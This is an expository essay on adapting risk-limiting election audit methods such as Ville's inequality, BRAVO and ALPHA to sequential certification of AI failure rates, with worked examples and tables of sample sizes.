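# Risk-limiting election audits as a template for sequential AI evaluation

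## What a risk-limiting audit guarantees and what it would mean for an AI system

A risk-limiting audit checks an election result after machines have counted the votes and before the result becomes final. Officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand. They stop once the sample gives strong enough evidence that the reported winner won; otherwise, they count every ballot. The audit guarantees that if the machines named the wrong winner, the chance that officials stop short of a full count is at most a limit they set in advance. Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, developed the first such methods in the late 2000s, and *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) reports that fifteen US states authorised or required the audits.

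People who test AI systems have a similar problem. Careful grading is expensive, so they want to grade as few outputs as they can, and the claim they are checking is often simply that the system fails on less than some tolerated share of tasks. They can decide when to stop grading with the same mathematics that election officials use to decide when they may stop drawing ballots.

### One contest

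Suppose 100,000 people vote for either Alice or Bob, and the machines report 54,000 votes for Alice and 46,000 for Bob. The paper ballots are stored in boxes, and officials have a ballot manifest, which lists how many ballots there are and where to find each one. Verified Voting's *What Is A Risk Limiting Audit* (2020) treats such a list as the minimum requirement for running the audit, and adds that the result means little unless voters checked their paper ballots before casting them. The officials draw and read ballots one at a time. They are checking only who won, not whether Alice received exactly 54,000 votes. Stark notes that exact tallies are practically impossible to get right.

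Officials can run the audit in two ways. In a ballot-polling audit, they read the sampled ballots without checking how the machine recorded each one. In a comparison audit, they compare their own reading of each sampled ballot, or batch of ballots, with the machine's record of it, which usually lets them stop sooner.

The full hand count separates risk-limiting audits from earlier ones. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) reports that members of a state working group found no existing method for deciding, from the errors in a sample, whether officials could safely stop or had to count everything. Earlier audits used a sample large enough that, if the outcome was wrong, it would probably contain at least one error. But real samples often contain an error or two even when the outcome is right, and these audits had no rule for what to do then, short of a full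 count at the first discrepancy. AI testing has a similar problem. Nearly every system fails sometimes, so a test that is likely to find at least one failure does little to show whether the failure rate is tolerable.

### What the risk limit is, and what it is not

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong reported outcome. The course notes *Auditing Elections* define an outcome as wrong if a full hand count of the paper ballots would show a different winner. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong outcome leads to a full count at least 95% of the time. The audit won't overturn a right outcome, because officials confirm it either from the sample or by counting every ballot.

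If a contest's reported outcome is wrong, the risk limit is the maximum chance that the random sample of ballots leads the audit to certify it anyway. The probability that a certified outcome is wrong is different, because it also depends on how often the machines report the wrong winner. If ten of 1,000 contests have the wrong reported winner and the risk limit is 5%, the audits will certify at most 0.5 wrong outcomes on average, along with 990 correct ones. At most about one certified result in 2,000 is then wrong.

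If a regulator examines 100 AI systems, 90 of which fail too often, the same 5% risk limit allows an average of 4.5 false certificates. If all ten good systems pass, 31% of the certificates are false. If only half of the good systems pass before the money for grading runs out, 47% are. In general, if a fraction w of the claims are false, and false claims pass with probability r and true ones with probability c, the false share of certificates is wr / (wr + (1 − w)c). The risk limit caps r but not w or c.

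Calculating the probability that a particular certified claim is false requires a prior, meaning an opinion about how likely the claim was to be false before sampling began. Bayesian audits state this prior openly. Huang, Rivest and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods*, call the result the upset probability and warn that it is not the risk. The two can be close. If the prior gives a tie a probability of one half and spreads the rest over genuine wins, stopping when the upset probability falls below 5% produces a risk limit of about 5.3%. With other priors, the risk limit is generally larger than the upset probability at which the audit stops, and the auditor has to calculate it separately.

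*Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019), which extends the method to counting encrypted votes, states the guarantee without implying a probability that the outcome is correct. When the procedure stops, either the declared outcome is correct or an event occurred whose probability was at most the risk limit. An AI certificate would need the same wording, because "certified at 5%" does not mean "95% likely to be safe".

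### The claim that the sample has to refute

A risk-limiting audit starts from the null hypothesis that the reported winner did not win. In the contest between Alice and Bob, that means Alice's true share of the vote is one half or less. Officials assume this is true until the ballots provide enough evidence to reject it.

A tie is the hardest version of the null to refute, because samples from a tie often look like a win for Alice, while samples from a contest she lost heavily rarely do. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) uses a tie as its null hypothesis and measures risk there, since an audit that rarely passes a tie passes a clear loss even more rarely.

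For an AI system, the claim concerns a defined pool of prompts, tasks or logged interactions. A grader marks each of the system's outputs 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it is not, and the failure rate is the average of those marks over the whole pool. The claim to be certified is that this rate is below a stated threshold, and the null hypothesis is that it is at or above the threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) sets up this test for large language models, though for a sample of fixed size, and finds the same worst case: a false pass is most likely when the true rate is at the threshold.

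An election audit and an AI evaluation both test a claim about the average of a finite list of bounded numbers, of which the auditor has seen a random sample. In the election case, *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) scores a vote for Alice as 1, a vote for Bob as 0 and an invalid ballot as one half, so "Alice beat Bob" becomes "the average score is above one half".

The choice of null hypothesis determines who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that a system complies, the provider gains nothing by handing over data, since weak evidence leaves the presumption in place, whereas a presumption of noncompliance gives the provider a strong incentive to supply evidence. They also point out that a test can only ever reject its null, so if the null is compliance,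 no amount of data can confirm it with statistical significance.

An election audit presumes that the reported result is wrong, and it limits the chance of confirming a wrong result. Some audits of AI companies instead presume in the company's favor. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a provider overstates the number of tokens it bills for, and its null hypothesis is that the provider is honest. The same mathematics then limits the chance of a false accusation. An audit that certifies an AI system as safe needs to presume that the system is unsafe, just as an election audit presumes that the reported result is wrong.

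### Why looking repeatedly breaks an ordinary test

Textbook tests assume that the tester chooses a sample size, collects the sample and looks at the results once. For example, a tester might want to show that a failure rate is below 10% by drawing items at random from a large pool. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 29 items is 4.7%, so "no failures in 29" is a valid test at the 5% level. "At most one failure in 46" (4.8%) and "at most two in 61" (4.9%) are also valid tests at that level.

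The tester plans on 29 items and gets one failure. Rather than give up over a single failure, she extends the sample to 46, and then to 61. Each step on its own respects the 5% limit, but a system exactly at the threshold now has three chances to pass, and the probability that it passes at one of them is 9.0%. More extensions raise that probability further. If she checked after every item and passed the system once its result cleared the threshold by a fixed number of standard errors, she would be certain to pass the borderline system eventually, provided she could keep sampling without limit.

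Careful evaluators also check results as they come in, which is sensible when every item costs money. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that the usual confidence interval for a benchmark score keeps its coverage only if the number of questions is fixed beforehand, and can lose it if the evaluator stops because the interval looks good. *CELEUS* (2026) makes the same criticism of existing methods that select test items in sequence, including Cer-Eval, whose practical version uses the same graded data to divide up the pool and to compute the interval.

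Waudby-Smith and colleagues distinguish an ordinary 95% interval from what an audit needs. An ordinary interval has at least a 95% chance of being right at each sample size considered separately. An audit needs at least a 95% chance that its intervals are right at all sample sizes at once, because nobody knows in advance when the officials will stop sampling.

### A gambler who bets against the null

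The solution is to track the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, item by item, that the null hypothesis is false. The odds are set so that each bet is fair if the failure rate is exactly 10%. For example, a bet could multiply her money by 1.05 when the system passes an item and by 0.55 when it fails. At a failure rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. At 15%, it is 0.975, so she loses money on average. She gains on average only if the failure rate is below 10%.

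Her money is a test supermartingale, a running score that starts at 1, never goes negative, and is not expected to grow if the null hypothesis is true. She can change the size of her bets based on earlier results, as long as she chooses each bet before she sees the item she is betting on.

How likely is she to reach 20 dollars if the null is true? Suppose she resolves to walk away the moment she gets there, and call the chance of that q. Her average takings are then at least 20 times q. But no way of stopping turns a fair or losing game into a winning one, so on average she walks away with at most the one dollar she brought. Hence 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 5%. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the general statement in 1939. For any risk limit α, if the null hypothesis is true,

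P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The bound covers all the looks together, so it holds however often the tester checks and whatever her reason for stopping. Statisticians call such a guarantee anytime-valid. The auditor can therefore certify the result when the score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a risk limit of 5%, and otherwise continue the audit. BRAVO is the simplest and most widely tried election audit method. The original proof for the sequential test behind it was complicated, but Stark gives a short one using Ville's inequality.

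The example also shows that this freedom requires testing more items. With the bet above, the gambler passes 20 dollars at the 62nd item if there are no failures, the 75th if there is one, and the 88th if there are two. The ordinary test needs 29, 46 and 61 items respectively, but the tester has to commit to one of those sample sizes before seeing any results.

Staking everything on each item is equivalent to the fixed test of 29 items. Each pass multiplies the bettor's money by 1/0.9, so 29 straight passes turn one dollar into about 21. A single failure leaves her with nothing, and she can't recover however many later items pass. The tester who planned on 29 items and found one failure was in the same position, though it was less obvious. Much of the work on election audits concerns how to choose a good stake between nothing and everything.

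The same bound lets officials keep sampling after the score has passed 1/α, for extra assurance, without adding to the risk. They may also stop sampling at any point, for any reason, and count every ballot. Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that doing so cannot raise the chance that a wrong outcome stands.

Much of the AI literature presents the same device as a moving interval. Each possible value of the failure rate has its own gambler, who bets against that value, and the interval keeps the values whose gamblers' wealth has not yet reached 1/α. The intervals produced as data arrive form a confidence sequence, which means that all of them contain the true rate with probability at least 1 − α. The tester certifies when the whole interval lies below the threshold. This requires no more samples than testing the threshold directly. In a simulated election by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the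 test rejected a 45% vote share for the winner after 975 ballots, exactly when the lower end of the interval rose past 45%.

### Where the counterparts match

An AI certificate would therefore be a claim, at a stated risk limit, that a specific version of the model has a failure rate below the threshold on a specific pool, as judged by a specific grader. The table lists each part of this claim beside its election counterpart.

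| Election audit | AI evaluation | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis: the reported winner did not win | Failure rate is at or above the threshold | Exact |
| Risk limit | Risk limit | Exact |
| Paper ballot | Item together with the system's output | Exact for stored outputs; doubtful if the system answers differently on each run |
| All ballots cast in the contest | The item pool | Exact within the pool; doubtful as a stand-in for real use |
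| Hand reading of a ballot | Trusted label from a grader | Doubtful |
| Reported margin | Distance between the failure rate and the threshold | Exact in its effect on sample size; doubtful because nobody reports it beforehand |
| Full hand count | Grading the whole pool, refusing approval, or repairing the system | Disputed |

A ballot stays as the voter marked it, but a language model may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. Researchers model this in different ways. *CELEUS* gives every item in the pool one fixed loss, as if it were a marked ballot. Hsu and Shekhar give every question its own probability of a correct answer and target the average of those probabilities. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a single prompt, samples answers to it repeatedly, and stops when it can place the probability of a bad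 answer above or below a limit. These are all legitimate targets, but they differ, so anyone issuing a certificate has to state which one it covers.

A larger problem is that a test set is usually only a sample from a wider population of prompts, whereas an election audit samples from all the ballots cast. *CELEUS* separates the failure rate in the pool of test items from the rate in the wider population and adds a correction for the gap. The correction depends on the size of the pool, so it stays the same even if every item is graded. For a pool of 10,000 items, with the 5% error allowance split evenly between estimating the pool's rate and correcting for the gap, it is about 1.5 percentage points either way, which is more than a threshold of 1%. The correction also assumes that the pool is a random draw from the population, which few test sets are.

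Hand readings can also be wrong, but Huang and colleagues assume that auditors retrieve the right ballots and apply the legal rules for voters' marks correctly. That is a mild assumption for most ballots, but assuming that a grader correctly judges whether an answer gives dangerous help is a strong one. The mathematics can't correct for grading errors, because every calculation takes the grader's decision as the truth. In *CELEUS*, the formulas are the same whether the label comes from an answer key, a person or another model. Paper ballots can also be unreliable, so election officials carry out a separate compliance audit before they rely on the sample.

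The margin determines how much checking is needed. A system whose failure rate is far below the threshold passes quickly, as a landslide does, while one just under it may use up the whole pool of test cases. Election officials know the reported margin before they draw the first ballot, so they can plan staffing. An AI tester has to use earlier tests or an automated grader to guess the margin. A bad guess slows the test but doesn't invalidate the guarantee, provided the tester makes it before seeing the results it is used on.

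### How much of this has AI research taken from elections

Very little AI work explicitly borrows from election audits. The clearest case is a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Algorithmic Auditing under Data Access Mandates* (2025), which builds a risk-limiting test of fairness in hiring tools. Hsu and Shekhar come close, since the method they describe as most similar to their own comes from work on risk-limiting financial audits. There may well be other cases, but AI researchers do not commonly refer to election audits.

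Recent work on AI evaluation often uses the same mathematics as risk-limiting audits. Hsu and Shekhar apply the 1/α rule to a fixed pool of questions, as does *CELEUS*. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) applies it to rankings of models. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) comes closest to the logic of an election audit, since its null hypothesis is "unsafe" and one of its theorems bounds the chance of certifying a setting before it is safe. These similarities come more from shared mathematical origins than from AI researchers borrowing from election audits. Stark describes ALPHA's scores as belonging to the same family of betting supermartingales that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas studied, and *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) includes a betting method by Waudby-Smith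 and co-authors among its comparisons.

Most of these AI methods estimate a score and stop when the interval is narrow enough, so their reported savings are in reaching a given precision. *CELEUS* reaches its target precision with 54–62% fewer graded items than its baselines, while Hsu and Shekhar find that uniform sampling sometimes beats their more sophisticated rules for picking questions. But an interval of the desired width can still include the threshold, which leaves the tester with a precise estimate but no certificate. An election audit instead stops when there is enough evidence for the decision, and its rules specify what officials must do if there isn't.

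## BRAVO: a sequential test against a fixed alternative

The multipliers in the gambler's bet, 1.05 for a pass and 0.55 for a failure, imply a guess that the true failure rate is 5.5%. A system with that rate passes 1.05 times as often as a system that fails on 10% of items, and fails 0.55 times as often. Statisticians call such a guess the alternative hypothesis. *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) introduced a ballot-polling audit that takes its alternative from the reported vote shares and keeps it for the whole audit.

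### Deriving the score

BRAVO applies the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The test compares how well two explanations fit the same sample. Suppose the machines report 55% of the vote for Alice and 45% for Bob, and the first three ballots drawn are for Alice, Alice and Bob. If the reported shares are right, the probability of drawing that sequence is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.136. If the contest was a tie, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. The ratio is 1.089, so the sample fits the reported result slightly better than it fits a tie.

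Officials return each ballot before drawing the next one, so the probabilities never change and the ratio is a product with one factor per ballot. A vote for Alice multiplies the score by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1, and a vote for Bob multiplies it by 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Ballots with no valid vote for either candidate leave it unchanged. In general, if the reported winner has a share p of the votes for the two candidates, and k of the n votes sampled are for the winner, the score is

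p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) / 0.5^n.

In a tied contest the average factor is 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1, so the score is a test supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, officials who stop when the score reaches 1/α confirm a wrong outcome with probability at most α.

With a risk limit of 5%, the audit stops at a score of 20. Thirty-two straight votes for Alice would be enough, but a sample from a 55–45 contest contains many votes for Bob. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* restates the rule as a minimum number of votes for the winner, which rises linearly with the sample size. In this contest, the minimum for a sample of n votes is 0.525n + 14.9, rounded up. Alice needs 68 of the first 100 votes, 330 of the first 600, or 540 of the first 1,000.

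The expected sample size comes from taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If Alice's true share is 55%, each ballot adds an average of 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, or about 0.0050, to the logarithm of the score. That logarithm must reach ln 20, about 3.00, for the audit to stop. Dividing the unrounded values gives an expected sample of roughly 598 ballots. Stark simulated 1,000 such audits and also got an average of 598.

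An audit needs far fewer ballots when the margin is wider. Lindeman and colleagues calculated the expected sample size for 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, and the median was 307 ballots.

Singer and McBurnett (2018), in *Orange County, CA Pilot Risk-Limiting Audit*, describe the use of BRAVO after a June 2018 primary. Officials used it because the county's machines couldn't link their electronic records to individual paper ballots, which ruled out comparing the two ballot by ballot. In the contest for assessor, Parrish had 358,634 votes and his two opponents had 161,462 between them. Because he needed a majority, the auditors could treat his opponents as one candidate. An auditor's account in Verified Voting's *Report on Second Risk-Limiting Audit under AB 2023 in Monterey County California* describes the same shortcut, with Wald's test applied directly.

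Orange County chose a risk limit of 20%, so its audits could stop at a score of 5. By BRAVO's formula, confirming Parrish's win with 69% of the vote should take about two dozen valid votes. The auditors had to pull more sheets than that, because ballots ran to several sheets and only about one sheet in 2.78 contained a given contest. The whole exercise cost under $4,000. For two closer contests, the county set no risk limit and recorded how much evidence the sample provided. BRAVO allows this because one divided by the score is a valid p-value at any point.

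### A threshold of 5% and an alternative of 2%

A candidate in an ordinary contest needs more than 50% of the vote. Certifying that an AI system fails on less than 5% of a pool is like auditing a supermajority contest in which passes need more than 95%. Stark gives BRAVO's form for supermajority contests, and it applies directly here. If t is the threshold failure rate and a is the failure rate assumed under the alternative, a pass multiplies the score by (1 − a)/(1 − t) and a failure multiplies it by a/t.

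Suppose earlier tests suggest that the system fails about 2% of the time. The tester draws items at random from the pool, with replacement. Each pass multiplies the score by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.032, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. If the system never fails, the score reaches 20 after 97 items. Each failure takes about 30 more passes to offset, so the tester can certify after 127 items with one failure, 158 with two, or 249 with five.

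If the true failure rate is 2%, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.95) + 0.02 × ln 0.4 per item, or about 0.0121. Dividing 3.00, the logarithm of the target score of 20, by that gives an expected sample of about 247 items. A risk limit of 1% raises the target score to 100 but increases the expected sample by only 54%, because the expected sample grows with the logarithm of the target.

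In an AI evaluation, no failure rate is reported beforehand, so the tester has to choose the alternative herself. The table gives the average number of items graded for several choices, ignoring the small amount by which the final score overshoots 20. A dash means that the system may never be certified, however many items she grades.

| Alternative | Straight passes needed | Average items if true rate is 1% | If 2% | If 3% | If 4% |
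|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 121 | 364 | – | – |
| 2% | 97 | 139 | 247 | 1,122 | – |
| 3% | 144 | 193 | 294 | 613 | – |
| 4% | 287 | 368 | 517 | 865 | 2,659 |

Each column has its smallest value where the alternative equals the true rate. Assuming too low a rate adds more grading than assuming too high a rate. A tester who assumes 3% when the true rate is 2% grades 47 extra items on average, while one who assumes 2% when the true rate is 3% grades about 500 extra. If the true rate is 4%, a tester who assumes 2% may never stop grading.

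### A good system that the test can't certify

Suppose the true failure rate is 4%, which meets the 5% threshold, and the tester has assumed 2%. A typical run of 25 items has 24 passes and one failure. The passes roughly double the score and the failure multiplies it by 0.4, so the score ends about 16% lower. The score breaks even at one failure in about 30.5 items, or 3.3%. At any higher failure rate, it tends to fall as the sample grows.

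A bet against the 5% threshold is favourable on average whenever the true rate is lower. At 4%, the average factor is 1.006, so the average score grows. But a few very lucky runs produce all of that growth, while the score in a typical run shrinks towards zero.

Some of those lucky runs do reach 20. To calculate how many, the tester can raise the score to a power h, chosen so that the game is exactly fair at the true failure rate q:

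(1 − q) × (pass factor)^h + q × (failure factor)^h = 1.

Ville's inequality, applied to the new score, bounds the chance of ever certifying the system at α^h. If q is 4%, h is about 0.45 and the bound is 26%, so an audit of this system has at least a 74% chance of never certifying it, even with unlimited grading. If q is 5%, h is 1 and the bound equals the risk limit.

BRAVO's score can be very low even when there is strong evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Suppose the tester has graded 5,000 items and found 200 failures. If she had committed to that sample size in advance, an ordinary test would reject a failure rate of 5% with a p-value below 0.001. BRAVO's score would be less than a trillionth. The score measures only whether the data fit the 2% rate she assumed better than they fit 5%, and a sample with 4% failures fits 5% much better. A falling score can therefore mean either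 that the system misses the threshold or that it is acceptable but worse than the tester assumed.

Elections have the same problem when the reported winner won, but by less than the machines reported. In the 55–45 contest, the break-even share is 52.5%. If Alice actually received 52%, the same calculation with h shows that the audit has at most about a 55% chance of ever confirming her win by sampling. When Stark simulated this case, at least one of the 1,000 audits needed more than 10 million ballots. If the machines had correctly reported 52%, the average would have been 3,590 ballots.

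This can happen even when the margin is large. In another of his simulations, the winner received 60% of the vote but the machines reported 70%, and some audits again ran past 10 million ballots. With the correct share reported, an audit of the same contest takes 149 ballots on average. The break-even share for a reported 70% is about 60.3%, just above the winner's true share. Underreporting the winner's share makes the audit longer, but it still finishes. With a true share of 55% and a reported share of 51%, the average rose from 598 ballots to 1,688.

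Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in audits limited to 2,000 draws from 20,000 ballots. When the true share was 55%, about 20% of audits with an alternative of 70% stopped within the limit, compared with 98–99% of those with an alternative of 55%. A higher limit would barely have helped, because at most about 21% of audits with the 70% alternative would ever stop, even with unlimited draws with replacement.

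One precaution is to choose an alternative slightly less favourable than the reported result, and Huang and colleagues include a small deduction of this kind in their description of BRAVO. In Stark's simulations, if the winner's true share is 55%, assuming 54% instead of 55% raises the average sample only from 598 ballots to 618. If the machines overstated the share and it is really 53%, the same change reduces the average sample from 3,076 to 1,946. An AI tester who expects a failure rate of 2% has a similar reason to assume 3%.

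In all of these cases the risk limit holds as long as the tester fixes the alternative before sampling. Huang and colleagues also tried a version of BRAVO that recalculates the score at each step, using the alternative that best fits the sample so far. Choosing the alternative after seeing the data inflates the score, so they had to raise the stopping score from 20 to about 62 to keep the risk at 5% in their experiments.

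### Betting that the system never fails

The most extreme alternative is a failure rate of zero, which means betting the whole score on each item passing. With a threshold of 5%, the score then exceeds 20 after 59 straight passes, compared with 97 for an alternative of 2%, but a single failure reduces it to zero permanently. The election equivalent is a reported share of 100%, where five straight votes for the winner confirm the result, but after one vote for the loser, only a full count can confirm it.

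Stark explains that if the claim is true, the boldest alternative always gives the highest expected score after the next draw, so an auditor who thinks only one draw ahead will choose it every time and eventually lose everything. The engineer John Kelly pointed out in 1956 that a gambler should instead maximise the long-run growth rate of her money. For a sequence of passes and failures, that means using the true rate as the alternative.

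A system with a 2% failure rate passes 59 items in a row only 30% of the time, and one with a 1% failure rate does so 55% of the time. Starting again with 59 fresh items after a failure would nearly double the risk.

The number 59 comes from a formula that works for any threshold. A system exactly at the threshold t passes n straight items with probability (1 − t)^n, and the tester needs this to be at most α, so

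n ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − t).

For small thresholds, −ln(1 − t) is close to t. With a risk limit of 5%, ln(1/α) is 2.996, so n is about 3/t. For a threshold of 5%, this approximation gives 60 items, one more than the exact answer.

The next table applies the formula to rarer failures. The last three columns give the figures for a less extreme alternative, set at 40% of the threshold, the same ratio as 2% to 5%.

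| Threshold | Straight passes, alternative of zero | Straight passes, alternative at 40% of threshold | Extra passes per failure | Average items if the alternative is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 97 | 30 | 247 |
| 1% | 299 | 496 | 152 | 1,273 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,990 | 1,526 | about 12,800 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 5.0 million | about 1.5 million | about 12.8 million |

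Certifying a threshold of 1 in 1,000 is laborious but feasible for many tasks. For 1 in 1,000,000, even the shortest run of straight passes that could certify a system would take a human grader 50,000 hours at one minute per item. No choice of alternative hypothesis avoids this, because a system exactly at the threshold has more than a 5% chance of passing every item in any shorter sample. A test that certified after fewer straight passes would therefore break the risk limit.

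These counts also understate how good the system has to be. To have a 95% chance of passing the zero-failure test, it needs a true failure rate of about one fifty-eighth of the threshold. A developer who wants a certificate for 1 in 1,000 therefore needs either a system that fails about once in 58,000 items or a longer test that allows some failures.

The pool also has to be large enough that it could contain a failure and still meet the threshold. In a pool of 10,000 items, one failure is a rate of 1 in 10,000, so the pool meets a threshold of 1 in 1,000,000 only if it contains no failures. If it contains exactly one, a tester who never draws the same item twice still has to grade 9,500 items to have a 95% chance of finding it.

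### The sense in which Wald's test is optimal

Wald proved that if the alternative is exactly true, no other test with the same error guarantee at every sample size rejects the null hypothesis with a smaller average sample. If the failure rate is exactly 2%, BRAVO averages about 247 items, and no valid method of sampling with replacement averages fewer. Stark notes, however, that a winner almost never receives exactly the reported share. The alternative is even less likely to be exactly true for an AI system, because the tester has only a rough idea of its failure rate.

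The result also assumes that the auditor checks the score after every draw. Election officials usually draw ballots in rounds and check the score only at the end of each round, and *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* shows that BRAVO is then no longer the most efficient test. The MINERVA audit from that paper and the later method in *PROVIDENCE* (Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski, 2023) are designed for sampling in rounds.

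BRAVO also loses its optimality when the sample size is limited. When Huang and colleagues ran it with an alternative of 51% and at most 2,000 ballots, its actual risk was 0.029%, far below the 5% allowed. With an alternative so close to a tie, each ballot changes the score very little. Only 6% of the audits reached 20 within the limit when the winner's true share was 52%, compared with 89% when it was 55%. An AI tester with a limit of 300 items and an alternative failure rate of 4% would have a similar problem. She needs 287 straight passes, and a single failure would raise the total to 309 items, which is over her limit. The zero-failure test doesn't allow any failures either, but it finishes after 59 items.

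Wald's original test certifies at an upper limit and also has a lower limit, at which it abandons sampling and goes to a full count. Huang and colleagues show that the lower limit is β/(1 − α), where β is the accepted chance of an unnecessary full count. With β at 10% and α at 5%, the lower limit is about 0.105, and a system with three failures in its first ten items would score below it. BRAVO sets β to zero, so its lower limit is also zero, and the score never reaches it as long as the alternative allows for some failures. BRAVO therefore has no rule that triggers a full count, though officials can order one at any time.

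## ALPHA: a test that adjusts its bets as results arrive

BRAVO fails to certify some good systems because its guess never changes. ALPHA, which Stark published in 2022, replaces that guess with a running estimate. Before each draw, the auditor estimates the winner's share from the ballots already read and uses that estimate as the alternative hypothesis for the next ballot only. The name stands for "Audit that Learns from Previously Hand-Audited Ballots".

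### The update rule

ALPHA works with scores between 0 and a known maximum u. Its null hypothesis is that their average is at most μ. For an AI system, a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so u is 1. Certifying a failure rate below 5% means showing that the average exceeds 95%, so μ is 0.95. The running score starts at 1, and a result X changes it as follows:

new score = old score × (1/u) × [X × η/μ + (u − X) × (u − η)/(u − μ)].

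The remaining symbol, η, is the auditor's current estimate of the average. It can't exceed u, and it must be above μ because the auditor is betting that the null hypothesis is false. When u is 1, a pass multiplies the score by η/μ and a failure multiplies it by (1 − η)/(1 − μ). An estimate of 98% gives the multipliers from the BRAVO example, about 1.032 and 0.4. BRAVO is the special case of ALPHA in which η never changes and the auditor returns each ballot before drawing the next.

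The proof that the score can't be expected to grow under the null takes only a few lines. Let θ be the true average of the items from which the auditor is about to draw. The multiplier is a straight-line function of X, so its expected value comes from putting θ in place of X. If θ equals μ, the expected multiplier is

(1/u) × [η + (u − η)] = 1.

Lower results always give lower multipliers because η is above μ. If θ is below μ, the expected multiplier is therefore below 1 at every draw, whatever the earlier results were. This makes the score a test supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 1/α with probability at most α.

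### Why the estimate can't use the current result

The proof assumes that η is fixed before the auditor draws the next item. Suppose a dishonest tester instead chooses η after seeing each result. She sets it to 1 after a pass, which raises her score by about 5%, and to 0.95 after a failure, which makes the multiplier 1 and leaves her score unchanged. Her score goes above 20 after 59 passes, no matter how many items fail along the way, so she could certify a system that fails half the time.

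Huang and colleagues made a milder version of this mistake in their variant of BRAVO. They refitted the alternative after each ballot, so every result influenced the bet placed on it. ALPHA leaves earlier multipliers unchanged and applies the new estimate only to the next draw.

Apart from this restriction, the auditor can estimate η however she likes. Stark suggests, for example, keeping it constant for 100 draws and then switching to the sample average, or using a Bayesian estimate. The auditor can also change how she estimates η partway through the audit.

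### Choosing an estimate is choosing a stake

Waudby-Smith and colleagues write the same test as a series of bets. In their method, RiLACS, each result multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(X − μ),

where λ sets the size of the bet. She gains when X is above μ and loses when it is below. The largest λ allowed is 1/μ, because with anything larger she could end up in debt. Stark's formula rearranges into exactly this form, with

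λ = (η − μ) / (μ(u − μ)).

If the gambler estimates a pass rate of 98% and the null is 95%, λ is about 0.63. She then stakes λμ, or 60%, of her money, which she loses if the next item fails. She stakes 40% if her estimate is 97%, and 20% if it is 96%. Her stake shrinks to zero as her estimate approaches 95%.

The table shows the effect of different stakes when a system fails on 2% of items. The second column gives the average multiplier per item. The third gives the average change in the logarithm of her money, which determines its long-run growth.

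| Share of money staked | Average multiplier | Average change in logarithm | Items to reach 20, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.009 | 0.0082 | 364 |
| 60% | 1.019 | 0.0121 | 247 |
| 80% | 1.025 | 0.0082 | 364 |
| 90% | 1.028 | −0.0007 | may never reach it |
| 100% | 1.032 | minus infinity | never, after one failure |

The average multiplier keeps rising with the stake, but her money grows fastest at a stake of 60%, which corresponds to the true failure rate, as Kelly's rule predicts. At 90%, she typically loses money even though every bet is favourable, because each failure takes nine-tenths of what she has and the passes between failures don't quite restore it.

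### How the estimate learns

Stark's simulations use what he calls a truncated shrinkage estimate. The auditor begins with a guess η₀, usually the reported result, and gives it the weight of d imaginary draws:

estimate = (d × η₀ + sum of the scores so far) / (d + number of draws so far).

Suppose a tester starts with an assumed pass rate of 98% and sets d to 100. This is like having already graded 100 items and found two failures. After she grades 200 real items and finds eight failures, her estimated failure rate is 10/300, or 3.3%. With d at 10 it would be 3.9%, and with d at 1,000 it would be 2.3%. As d grows without limit, the estimate approaches the starting 2% regardless of the results, and ALPHA becomes BRAVO.

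The truncation applies when the estimated pass rate falls to the null value or below. The auditor then replaces the estimate with a value slightly above the null, and this gap narrows as the sample grows. She therefore stakes and loses very little while she waits for better results. Stark also caps the estimate at u and mentions u as a possible starting value. For pass/fail results, starting at u would mean staking everything until the first failure.

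The choice of d doesn't affect the risk limit, so an AI tester can take η₀ from a test of an earlier model version even if she doubts that it still applies. She should then choose a small d.

### ALPHA against BRAVO

Stark compared the two methods by simulating 1,000 audits of each contest at a risk limit of 5%, with a cap of 10 million ballots per audit. The table gives some of the average sample sizes. A dash means at least one audit exceeded the cap.

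| True share | Reported share | ALPHA, d = 10 | ALPHA, d = 100 | ALPHA, d = 1,000 | BRAVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 822 | 702 | 608 | 598 |
| 55% | 51% | 820 | 788 | 982 | 1,688 |
| 55% | 70% | 950 | 1,402 | 7,434 | – |
| 60% | 70% | 195 | 197 | 326 | – |
| 50.5% | 50.5% | 102,500 | 91,024 | 79,414 | 58,266 |

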